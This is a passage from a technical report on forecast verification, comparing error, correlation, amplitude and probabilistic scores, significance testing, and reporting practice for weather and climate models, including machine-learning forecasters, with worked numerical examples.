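To compare forecasts with different targets, they proposed a potential RMSE skill score:

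potential skill = 1 − √[(1 − R²) / (1 − γ²)]

Here γ is the correlation between the observations and those made one lead time earlier. The numerator comes from the RMSE the forecast would have after ideal linear correction, and the denominator from the RMSE of the best weighted combination of climatology and persistence. With R = 0.8 and γ = 0.6, the potential skill is 25%.

| Solar forecast with the lowest | Actual RMSE skill | Potential RMSE skill |
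|---|---|---|
| MSE | 36.13% | 36.42% |
| MAE | 33.65% | 36.07% |

The gap in actual skill is 2.5 percentage points, which is large given that even the worst of the 32,400 sets had a skill of 27.26%. The gap in potential skill is only 0.35 points, so the MAE forecast looked worse mostly because of its calibration, not because it had a weaker relationship with the weather.

The potential score ranks forecasts of the same observations at the same lead time exactly as R does, if R is positive. It is mainly useful for comparing results from different places or papers. It misses the same errors as R, and Mayer and Yang found that some badly biased forecasts had high potential skill. They accept that several metrics can give insight into a forecast, but say that the final judgment should be based on the one that matches the forecaster's instructions.

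That seems a good answer to the objection. The forecaster needs one stated target, and the verifier should choose the best forecast with a score that suits that target. The verifier can then use other scores to find what is wrong with the forecast, without changing what the forecaster should have issued. Where users have different targets, developers can make a separate forecast for each. In another solar study, Mayer optimised one set of forecasts for MAE and another for MSE, and found that which method was best also depended on the target.

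Tveter is less worried about competing scores, because most of them have the same best forecast when the possible outcomes follow a normal distribution. The handbook suggests that the distribution may not be normal if the choice of best model consistently depends on the score. This is reasonable for MSE and MAE, but MSE and correlation can disagree even when all the distributions are normal, because one forecast has too much amplitude.

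### Choosing the flattering score

A second worry is that a longer list of scores gives people more chances to find one that makes their model look good. *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems* (Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that grew out of a 2024 workshop at the University of Reading, points out that anyone who supplies forecasts has an incentive to overrate them. Even with objective scores, a supplier can pick the measures, variables and periods that suit the system, and then generalise from them. The paper suggests that the smoothness of machine-learning forecasts is probably one result, since some scores favour properties that don't benefit users.

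Suppose two systems are equally good, and the supplier of one compares them on 20 independent combinations of score, variable and region. If each test has a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing a significant advantage for the supplier's system, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Real scores are correlated, which usually lowers this figure, but weather centres often compare hundreds of combinations, which raises it.

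Reporting only one score doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose it. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) argues that papers at leading machine-learning conferences, including some best-paper winners, used inadequate baselines. For example, some compared long-range forecasts of seasonal data only with methods that ignore the seasons. Others used percentage errors on data clearly unsuited to them.

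A fixed set of scores gives a supplier less freedom than either a single score or an open-ended list. If every supplier has to report b, λ, R and RMSE, none can hide damping behind a low RMSE or a bias behind a high correlation. But suppliers can still choose the region, the season and the observations. Tveter gives the example of removing suspect observations. If a verifier discards every observation that differs greatly from any one of the models, a model with occasional large errors benefits, because its worst forecasts are left out of the score. Discarding only observations that differ greatly from all the models would be fairer.

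Bröcker and colleagues recommend standard scores that the community can track over time, though they warn that standard data may lead developers to tune their models to the benchmark. They also want tests on which machine-learning models do badly, but admit it isn't clear how to find them. Storm Ciarán, which hit north-west Europe in November 2023, may provide one. According to a study they cite, machine-learning models generally predicted the storm's track correctly but not the strength of its winds, an error that a verifier who looked only at position errors would have missed.

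They also ask whether it is circular to train and evaluate a model with the same score, or whether using a different score would put the model at an unfair disadvantage. If users want forecasts of the mean, MSE is a fair way to choose between models, including those trained on it. But evaluating with MSE can't show whether it was the right score to train on, so the diagnostic scores, which are meant to find faults, should include some that weren't used in training.

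### Rankings and the Kling-Gupta efficiency

Several scores often don't produce an overall ranking. If one forecast has the lower RMSE and another the better amplitude, someone who has to buy one of them still needs a way to decide. One response is to combine the scores. The best-known combination in hydrology is the Kling-Gupta efficiency (KGE), which Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2009:

KGE = 1 − √[(R − 1)² + (λ − 1)² + (β − 1)²]

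Here β is the mean forecast divided by the mean observation. A perfect forecast has a KGE of 1. The first two forecasts in the earlier table have the same MSE and correlation, but the one with full amplitude has a KGE of 0.80 and the damped one has a KGE of 0.55.

Giving the formula's three terms equal weight is a judgement about which errors matter, even though it makes the formula look neutral. Two unbiased forecasts, one with R = 0.9 and λ = 1 and the other with R = 1 and λ = 0.9, both have a KGE of 0.9. Their normalised MSEs are 0.20 and 0.01, so by that measure the imperfect correlation is twenty times worse.

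The bias term can also give strange results, because a ratio of means depends on where the scale starts. The ten daily temperatures from the beginning of this report have a KGE of 0.75 in °C. If we express them as anomalies from 14 °C, the mean forecast is +1.0 °C and the mean observation is +0.2 °C, so β is 5 and the KGE falls to −3.0, even though the errors are the same. The problem is less serious for river flow, which has a natural zero, but it makes KGE unsuitable for anomalies.

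Even the published versions of the KGE differ. *Reclaiming First Principles* (2026) describes a 2012 variant that divides the standard deviations of the predicted and real flows by their respective means before comparing them, to separate bias from variability more cleanly. A model that predicts exactly twice the real flow every day scores −0.41 on the original KGE and 0 on the variant.

Tyralis and Papacharalampous proved that no method of fitting a linear model can maximise both KGE and the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, hydrologists' name for the MSE skill score against the observed mean. With a correlation of 0.8, the two best fits score as follows:

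| Method | Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency | KGE |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Regression that maximises KGE | 0.60 | 0.80 |

They then predicted the daily flow of ten French rivers from the flow on the previous one or two days, fitting the models to data from 1999 to 2008. For every river, least squares had the better Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency over those years and the other method had the better KGE. Data from the next ten years showed a similar pattern. They suggest asking "What property does each metric optimize?" rather than which metric is better. The answer for KGE is still incomplete, because nobody has shown which feature of the possible outcomes, such as the mean or median, a forecaster should predict to score best on it.

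Finding a forecast's faults doesn't require a ranking, and a composite is less useful for this than its component scores. A KGE of 0.55 could come from a damped forecast, a biased one or one with a poor correlation. A user who has to choose a forecast can first discard any that another beats on every relevant score, as with the solar forecasts that were not on the Pareto front. Choosing among the rest requires a judgement about which errors matter more. A composite is a legitimate way to express that judgement if its author explains the weights and the users agree with them. Otherwise, it is accurate to report no overall ranking, because different users should choose different forecasts.

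### Scores that ignore uncertainty

MSE, correlation, bias and amplitude all compare single forecast values with observations, so they don't show whether the forecaster estimated the uncertainty realistically. *BAMCAFE* (Chen and Li, 2021), which presents a method for forecasting turbulent systems, treats quantifying that uncertainty as equally important as predicting the best single value.

An example in Tveter's handbook shows how a forecast without probabilities can lead to a bad decision. A kiosk costs $5,000 to open for a day and $1,000 to keep closed. It takes in $10,000 if the day is dry and nothing if it rains. The owner should open unless the chance of rain is above 60%. If the chance is 55%, a forecaster who has to name the likelier outcome will say rain, and the owner will wrongly stay closed.

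Probabilistic scores such as the CRPS assess the whole range of outcomes a forecast allows for. Suppose three forecasters predict the same mean temperature and differ only in how much uncertainty they state. The outcomes are normally distributed around that mean with a standard deviation of 2 °C. The last column gives the relative entropy, which measures how far the stated distribution is from the true one and is 0 if they match.

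| Stated standard deviation | MSE of the mean (°C²) | Expected CRPS (°C) | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 °C (overconfident) | 4 | 1.36 | 6.11 |
| 2 °C (correct) | 4 | 1.13 | 0 |
| 6 °C (underconfident) | 4 | 1.66 | 0.65 |

MSE can't distinguish the correct, underconfident and overconfident forecasters. CRPS and relative entropy both rank the correct forecaster first, but CRPS ranks the underconfident one last, while relative entropy ranks the overconfident one last. Evaluating probabilistic forecasts therefore still requires more than one score.

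The same thing happens with real forecasts. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues compared forecasts of the chance of a solar flare the next day, for 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. But Dublin did better on the logarithmic score, which depends on the probability the forecast gave to what actually happened. Dublin scored 0.587, while the Korean agency scored infinity, the worst possible value, because at least once it had given the actual outcome a probability of zero. The paper shows these average scores next to three kinds of diagnostic graph, so readers can see who did better and why.

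Relative entropy can also measure how much information a forecast adds to climatology. Chen and Fu use it similarly, to compare their estimates with the long-run distribution of the flow. For normal distributions, it splits into a signal term, which grows as the forecast mean moves away from the long-run mean, and a dispersion term, which depends on the ratio of the two spreads. If the climatology has a mean of 14 °C and a standard deviation of 4 °C, a forecast with a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C has a signal of 1.13 and a dispersion of 0.32.

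This version doesn't use the observations, so an overconfident forecast can score well. If the forecaster cuts the stated standard deviation to 0.5 °C, the dispersion rises to 1.59, whether or not the added confidence is justified. The risk is smaller for Chen and Fu, who have exact formulas for the uncertainty within their model and also compare their estimates with the true flow. Elsewhere, such a measure needs to be reported with a score that compares the stated probabilities with what happened.

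Probabilistic scores would in principle remove the conflict between targets, because a user can take the mean, the median or any other value from a full distribution. But Mayer and Yang note that probabilistic methods take more computation, that many applications still need a single value, and that a forecast with a better CRPS doesn't always produce single values with a lower MSE or MAE. A centre that publishes both an ensemble and its mean therefore has to verify them separately.

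## Computing and reporting the scores

Before calculating bias, amplitude ratio, correlation and RMSE, a verifier has to decide what to count as the truth, which climatology to subtract, how to weight different parts of the map and how to combine dates. Each choice can change which forecast looks better.

### Which truth to use

In the slides for NCEP, Fanglin Yang scored two versions of the US global model, first each against its own analysis and then both against the average of the two analyses. The switch changed the RMSE a lot for winds and less for height and temperature. It hardly changed the anomaly correlation, except for winds at the start of the forecast.

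A forecast scored against its own analysis has no error at the start, because it begins from that analysis. Later in the forecast, the correlation was probably steadier because analyses can differ in their average wind and in the strength of its variations, neither of which affects a correlation. Yang recommends using a common analysis to compare models or experiments. The average of two analyses favors neither model, but it is slightly too smooth. If each analysis has a variance of 1 and they correlate at 0.9, their average has a variance of 0.95, which makes every λ about 3% too high.

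Scoring forecasts against the same reference data can still favour one of them. *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (Chen, Uebbing and colleagues, 2026) compared wind forecasts for up to three days ahead at 12 weather stations. It tested GraphCast, Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 and HRES, which is ECMWF's physics-based high-resolution forecast.

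| Forecast | RMSE against stations (m/s) | RMSE against ERA5 (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.89 | 1.31 |
| GraphCast | 2.94 | 1.14 |
| FourCastNet 3 | 2.96 | 1.24 |

HRES was the most accurate when scored against the stations and the least accurate when scored against ERA5. The two machine-learning models were trained on ERA5 and started their forecasts from it, which gave them an advantage when ERA5 was the reference.

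ERA5 had an RMSE of 2.71 m/s at the stations because its grid is too coarse to resolve narrow fjords. If a forecast's departures from ERA5 were unrelated to ERA5's own errors, its squared RMSE at the stations would equal its squared RMSE against ERA5 plus ERA5's squared RMSE at the stations. That would give station RMSEs of 2.94 m/s for GraphCast, 2.98 for FourCastNet 3 and 3.01 for HRES. The machine-learning models' actual RMSEs were close to these values, but HRES had a lower RMSE than calculated, so some of its departures from ERA5 probably corrected ERA5's errors. The calculation is rough because the published figures are averages over stations.

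The station scores are more relevant to someone who needs the wind at a harbour or an airport. An analysis is more useful for checking patterns over a whole hemisphere, most of which has no stations.

### The climatology

Subtracting the same climatology from the forecast and the observation doesn't change the difference between them, so the MSE stays the same, but λ and R can change. The South Korean climate centre APCC (2025) moved the base period for its seasonal forecasts from 1991–2010 to 1993–2016, so the middle of the period is now four years later. In a place that warms by 0.3 °C per decade, every anomaly would fall by about 0.12 °C. That is negligible for daily weather, but it could matter for seasonal averages, which vary much less.

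A climatology based on too few years makes the correlation look too high. Its errors affect the forecast and observed anomalies equally, so the two appear to agree more than they do. For a forecast with full amplitude, the correlation changes from R to

(R + v) / (1 + v)

where v is the variance of the climatology's error divided by the variance of the true anomalies. Averaging three years of observations for a single calendar date gives v = 1/3, which raises a correlation of 0.5 to 0.63. Chen and colleagues had only three years of station data for their climatology, but they averaged over a 61-day window around each date. That gives 183 values. Even if only 60 of them count as independent, the correlation would rise only to 0.51.

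When climatology is the baseline, WMO's *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)* leaves out the year being forecast, which raises the MSE of climatology by 11% with 20 years of data. If neighbouring years are correlated, centres should leave out three years at a time and verify only the middle one. The same rule applies to bias corrections and any other statistics fitted to past observations.

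### Area weights

Leaving out the area weights can reverse a ranking. The regions poleward of 60° cover 13% of the Earth's surface but take up a third of the rows on a regular latitude-longitude grid. Suppose two forecasts have these MSEs:

| Forecast | Poleward of 60° | Elsewhere | Weighted MSE | Unweighted MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.40 | 2.00 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.57 | 1.67 |

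Forecast A is better over most of the world and has the lower weighted MSE, but B wins without weights.

The WMO standard weights each grid point by the cosine of its latitude and gives every station a weight of 1. Bonavita and Geer describe a nearly identical weighting formula for grids at ECMWF. ECMWF uses the same weights to compute the mean anomaly, the activity and the correlation, as the formula connecting MSE with b, λ and R requires.

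Masi and Balestriero (2025), in *SAFE*, object that such weights treat the Earth as a perfect sphere. They calculate that this makes the weight of the cells at the poles 0.7% too high on a 1.5° grid and 504% too high on a 0.25° grid. The 0.7% is plausible, because the Earth's polar radius is 0.3% shorter than its equatorial radius. But the Earth's shape is the same at every resolution, so it can't explain the 504%. It seems more likely that the calculations handle the last row of cells differently. On the finer grid, the cells around each pole cover about a millionth of the Earth's surface, so their weight hardly affects a global score.

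### Combining dates

Only the correlation computed by pooling the dates is consistent with the pooled MSE; the average of the correlations of separate maps may not be. In the earlier example, the correlations of two maps averaged 0, but the pooled correlation was 0.95. Both maps had λ = 1 and no bias. Putting R = 0 into the formula for MSE gives a normalised MSE of 2, but the pooled forecasts actually have a normalised MSE of 0.11.

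The simplest way to keep the scores consistent is to store averages of squares and products for each date and calculate the scores at the end. For winds, NCEP stores the average squared forecast wind speed (A), the average squared analysed wind speed (B) and the average dot product of the two winds (C). The MSE is A + B − 2C. These averages and the mean winds also give λ and R for any set of dates.

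Bonavita and Geer explain that ECMWF's method of averaging the scores of separate forecasts provides a sample of scores for significance tests. A verifier who has stored the squares and products for each date can both pool them for the main result and resample the dates to estimate its uncertainty.

### Testing whether a difference is real

Some days are hard for every model, so two forecasts for the same day tend to have similar errors. Comparing them date by date removes most of this shared variation. Suppose the daily MSEs of two models each have a standard deviation of 10 and correlate at 0.98, and one model is better by 0.5 on average over 100 days. The daily differences then have a standard deviation of

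√(2 × 10² × 0.02) = 2

The standard error of the mean difference is 2/√100 = 0.2, and the 95% confidence interval for the improvement is about 0.1 to 0.9. Treating the scores as two unrelated samples would make the standard error seven times larger and widen the interval to between −2.3 and 3.3.

This calculation assumes that the daily differences are independent, but a weather pattern that suits one model may last several days. If the correlation between one day's difference and the next is 0.2, and it shrinks by the same factor with each further day (0.04 after two days, and so on), the standard error grows by a factor of √(1.2/0.8) = 1.22. The interval widens to 0.02–0.98, which barely excludes zero.

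Block resampling allows for this dependence without assuming how it fades over time. The verifier cuts the period into blocks of consecutive days, keeping both models' scores for each day together, and draws blocks at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as long as the original. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the resampled score differences forms the confidence interval. The blocks need to be longer than a typical spell of weather, but there must be enough of them for the samples to vary.

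Chen and colleagues resampled their data in blocks of different lengths. They also did a separate test in which they resampled the 12 stations instead of the days. These are the results for the differences in RMSE, in m/s:

| Comparison | Difference | 1-day blocks | 14-day blocks | Resampled stations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3 − GraphCast | 0.029 | 0.019 to 0.038 | 0.015 to 0.043 | −0.113 to 0.157 |
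| FourCastNet 3 − HRES | 0.073 | 0.062 to 0.085 | 0.055 to 0.091 | 0.005 to 0.135 |
| GraphCast − HRES | 0.044 | 0.034 to 0.055 | 0.029 to 0.058 | −0.074 to 0.164 |

The longer blocks made the intervals roughly 40 to 60% wider, but all three differences stayed significant. When the researchers resampled stations, only the difference between FourCastNet 3 and HRES was significant. The two results are compatible because resampling days tests whether the ranking would hold at these 12 stations in other weather, while resampling stations tests whether it would hold at other places like them. Seven years of data are enough for the first test, but 12 stations are few for the second.

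To plan a test, a verifier can estimate the number of forecasts needed as

n = (1.96 × k × s / d)²

where d is the difference to detect, s is the standard deviation of the paired differences and k is the factor for dependence. If s is 4% of the average score and k is 1.2, an interval of ±0.5% takes about 350 forecasts. However, a real improvement of 0.5% would then come out as significant only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 720 forecasts, and halving the difference to detect would take four times as many again.

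Testing many scores requires a stricter significance threshold for each. With 20 independent tests, each needs a threshold of about 0.26% to keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5%.

Seasonal forecasts have far fewer cases. With 20 independent winters and a correlation of 0.5, the usual 95% interval runs from 0.07 to 0.77. Using thousands of grid points doesn't narrow the interval much, because neighbouring points share the same 20 winters.

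### Breaking down an average

A model can have the best average score and still be worse where a particular user lives. Ben Bouallègue, Janoušek and Olivetti (2025), in *Does better mean better forecasts for everyone?*, looked for such differences by comparing 2-metre temperature forecasts in summer 2025 from ECMWF's single-forecast machine-learning model, AIFS Single, and its physics-based control forecast. AIFS Single had the lower average RMSE at every lead time in the extratropics of both hemispheres.

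They then calculated the RMSE at each grid point and the percentage of points where AIFS Single was better. They repeated this for land, ground below 500 m, richer areas and urban areas, and divided each percentage by the one for the whole region. For example, if AIFS Single were better at 70% of all points and 77% of low-lying ones, the ratio would be 1.1.

AIFS Single was better at more than half of the points in both hemispheres. In the north, it did relatively well over low ground. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues suggest that this may be because low ground has more observations, and that a finer grid could help in the mountains. In the south, the results depended more on whether a point was over land or sea. The patterns for wealth and cities were weaker and seemed to follow those for land in general.

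Counting the points where a model does better ignores the size of the differences. A model whose MSE is lower by 0.1 at 70% of points and higher by 0.5 at the rest has the lower MSE at most points but the higher MSE on average. The comparison also used only RMSE. Because AIFS Single was trained to minimise squared error, maps of λ and R would be needed to show where it predicted the temperature better and where its forecasts only varied less.

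RMSE can also differ between regions because the weather varies more in some than in others. Masi and Balestriero scored six machine-learning models by country, subregion, income group, and land or water. By a lead time of two days, all six models had larger errors in richer countries. Masi and Balestriero interpret this as a bias against those countries, but many rich countries are in the middle latitudes, where temperature and pressure vary more than in the tropics. Dividing each region's RMSE by its observed standard deviation would show how much of the gap remains after accounting for this variability.

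They also found that from about one week ahead, FuXi had the smallest gaps between groups and was therefore the "most fair" model. Part of this result may be due to the large loss of activity that ECMWF found in FuXi after day 5, because lower activity can shrink the gaps. Suppose two regions have observed standard deviations of 1 and 3 °C, and the correlation is 0.5 in both. Unbiased forecasts with full amplitude have RMSEs of 1 and 3 °C, a gap of 2 °C. If the amplitude is reduced to minimize squared error, the RMSEs fall to 0.87 and 2.60 °C, and the gap shrinks to 1.73 °C.

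Grouping cases by what was observed can also make an unbiased forecast look biased. When Chen and colleagues looked only at observed winds of at least 10.8 m/s, HRES forecasts were too low by 5.5 m/s on average. Some underestimation is inevitable in such a sample, because even an unbiased forecast with full amplitude predicts on average only R times the observed departure from the mean, where R is the correlation. With a correlation of about 0.69 and observed winds averaging nearly 8 m/s above normal, this effect would account for roughly 2.5 of the 5.5 m/s. A fairer test would also include cases where the model forecast strong winds that didn't occur.

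### The WMO standard for long-range forecasts

The *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)* covers forecasts from 30 days to two years ahead. It asks for results at three levels of detail:

| Level | What centres report for single-valued forecasts |
|---|---|
| Large regions | one MSE skill score each for the tropics and the northern and southern extratropics |
| Points on a 2.5° grid | R, λ, bias, the MSE of the forecast and of climatology, the skill score and the number of pairs |
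| Tables for each grid point | how often each forecast category (below, near or above normal) went with each observed one |

The main variables are air temperature, rainfall and sea-surface temperature. Centres report separate results for each season and lead time, and for El Niño and La Niña periods if there are enough of them. Probability forecasts have their own scores and diagrams. The standard also calls for significance estimates and for hindcasts (forecasts of past seasons made with the current system) that cover as long a period as possible.

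To get a regional skill score, a centre divides the weighted sum of the forecast MSEs by the same sum for climatology and subtracts the result from 1. This avoids giving too much influence to places where the weather hardly varies. For example, at two equally weighted points, the forecast might have MSEs of 1 and 0.2 where climatology has 4 and 0.1. The skill scores at the two points are 0.75 and −1, which average −0.13. Using the sums gives a skill of 0.71, which better reflects the total reduction in squared error.

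These details come from a text of November 2007. WMO (2023) has since reissued the manual that contained it as the *Manual on the WMO Integrated Processing and Prediction System*, which it updated in 2024. Centres should now follow the updated manual. According to WMO's *WIPPS Seasonal Prediction*, 15 centres supply seasonal forecasts defined in the manual, and a lead centre uses the manual's standard metrics to verify hindcasts with lead times of weeks.

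Scores from different centres may not be fully comparable even when they are computed with the same formulas. ECMWF's *Verification methodology* warns that centres' hindcasts differ in their years, start dates and ensemble sizes, which affects estimates of forecast quality. Restricting a comparison to the years common to all centres would remove one of these differences but shrink the sample.

### A worked report

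Suppose two unbiased systems, X and Y, forecast temperature in a region where the observed standard deviation is 5 °C. X keeps the full observed amplitude at every lead time. Y reduces its amplitude so that λ = R.

| Lead time | System | b (°C) | λ | R | RMSE (°C) | Normalised MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | X | 0 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| Day 1 | Y | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
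| Day 5 | X | 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 3.2 | 0.40 |
| Day 5 | Y | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 3.0 | 0.36 |
| Day 10 | X | 0 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 5.2 | 1.10 |
| Day 10 | Y | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 0.80 |

At day 10, Y's RMSE is 15% lower than X's and beats climatology's 5.0 °C, while X's does not. Y's whole advantage comes from its lower amplitude, since the correlations are the same at every lead time and neither system has a bias. Readers could not tell this from RMSE alone. Multiplying X's day-10 anomalies by 0.45 would give X the same RMSE as Y.

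Like the damped forecasts discussed earlier, Y has the drawback of predicting too few extremes. If temperatures follow a normal distribution, they are more than 10 °C from average on about one day in 22, but at day 10 Y almost never predicts such a departure.

A reader can use the same table to separate damping from better prediction when both are present. Suppose a third system, Z, has λ = R = 0.55 at day 10. Its normalised MSE is 0.70, which is 0.40 lower than X's. Rescaling X would lower its MSE from 1.10 to 0.80, so 0.30 of the gap comes from damping. The other 0.10 comes from Z's higher correlation, which X could not match by rescaling.

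Readers also need to know how the verifier got the numbers. A note under the table might read:

> We scored one forecast a day from each system for temperature at 2 metres over 20–90°N, for all of 2025. We used ERA5 as the truth and a 1991–2020 climatology for each day of the year. We weighted by area and averaged squares and products over dates before calculating λ and R. At day 10, Y's RMSE was 0.8 °C lower than X's (95% interval 0.7 to 0.9 °C, from paired 7-day blocks).

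The narrow interval in this invented note means Y's lower RMSE is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show whether the cause is damping or better prediction.

### What to look for in a published evaluation

- **Truth:** Did the verifier score all the forecasts against the same truth, and did any of the models learn from it or start from it?
- **Formulas:** Which climatology and weights did the verifier use, did the correlation subtract the map mean, and how did the verifier combine dates?
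- **Amplitude:** Does the report give b, λ and R next to RMSE for each lead time?
- **Detail:** For maps, is there a power spectrum to show whether small features are too weak or too strong?
- **Baseline:** Does the comparison include climatology and the best system already in use?
- **Uncertainty:** Is there a confidence interval for the paired difference that allows for dependent days, and how many dates and places does it cover?
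- **Breakdown:** Are there results for separate regions and seasons, and did the verifier choose these before seeing the scores?
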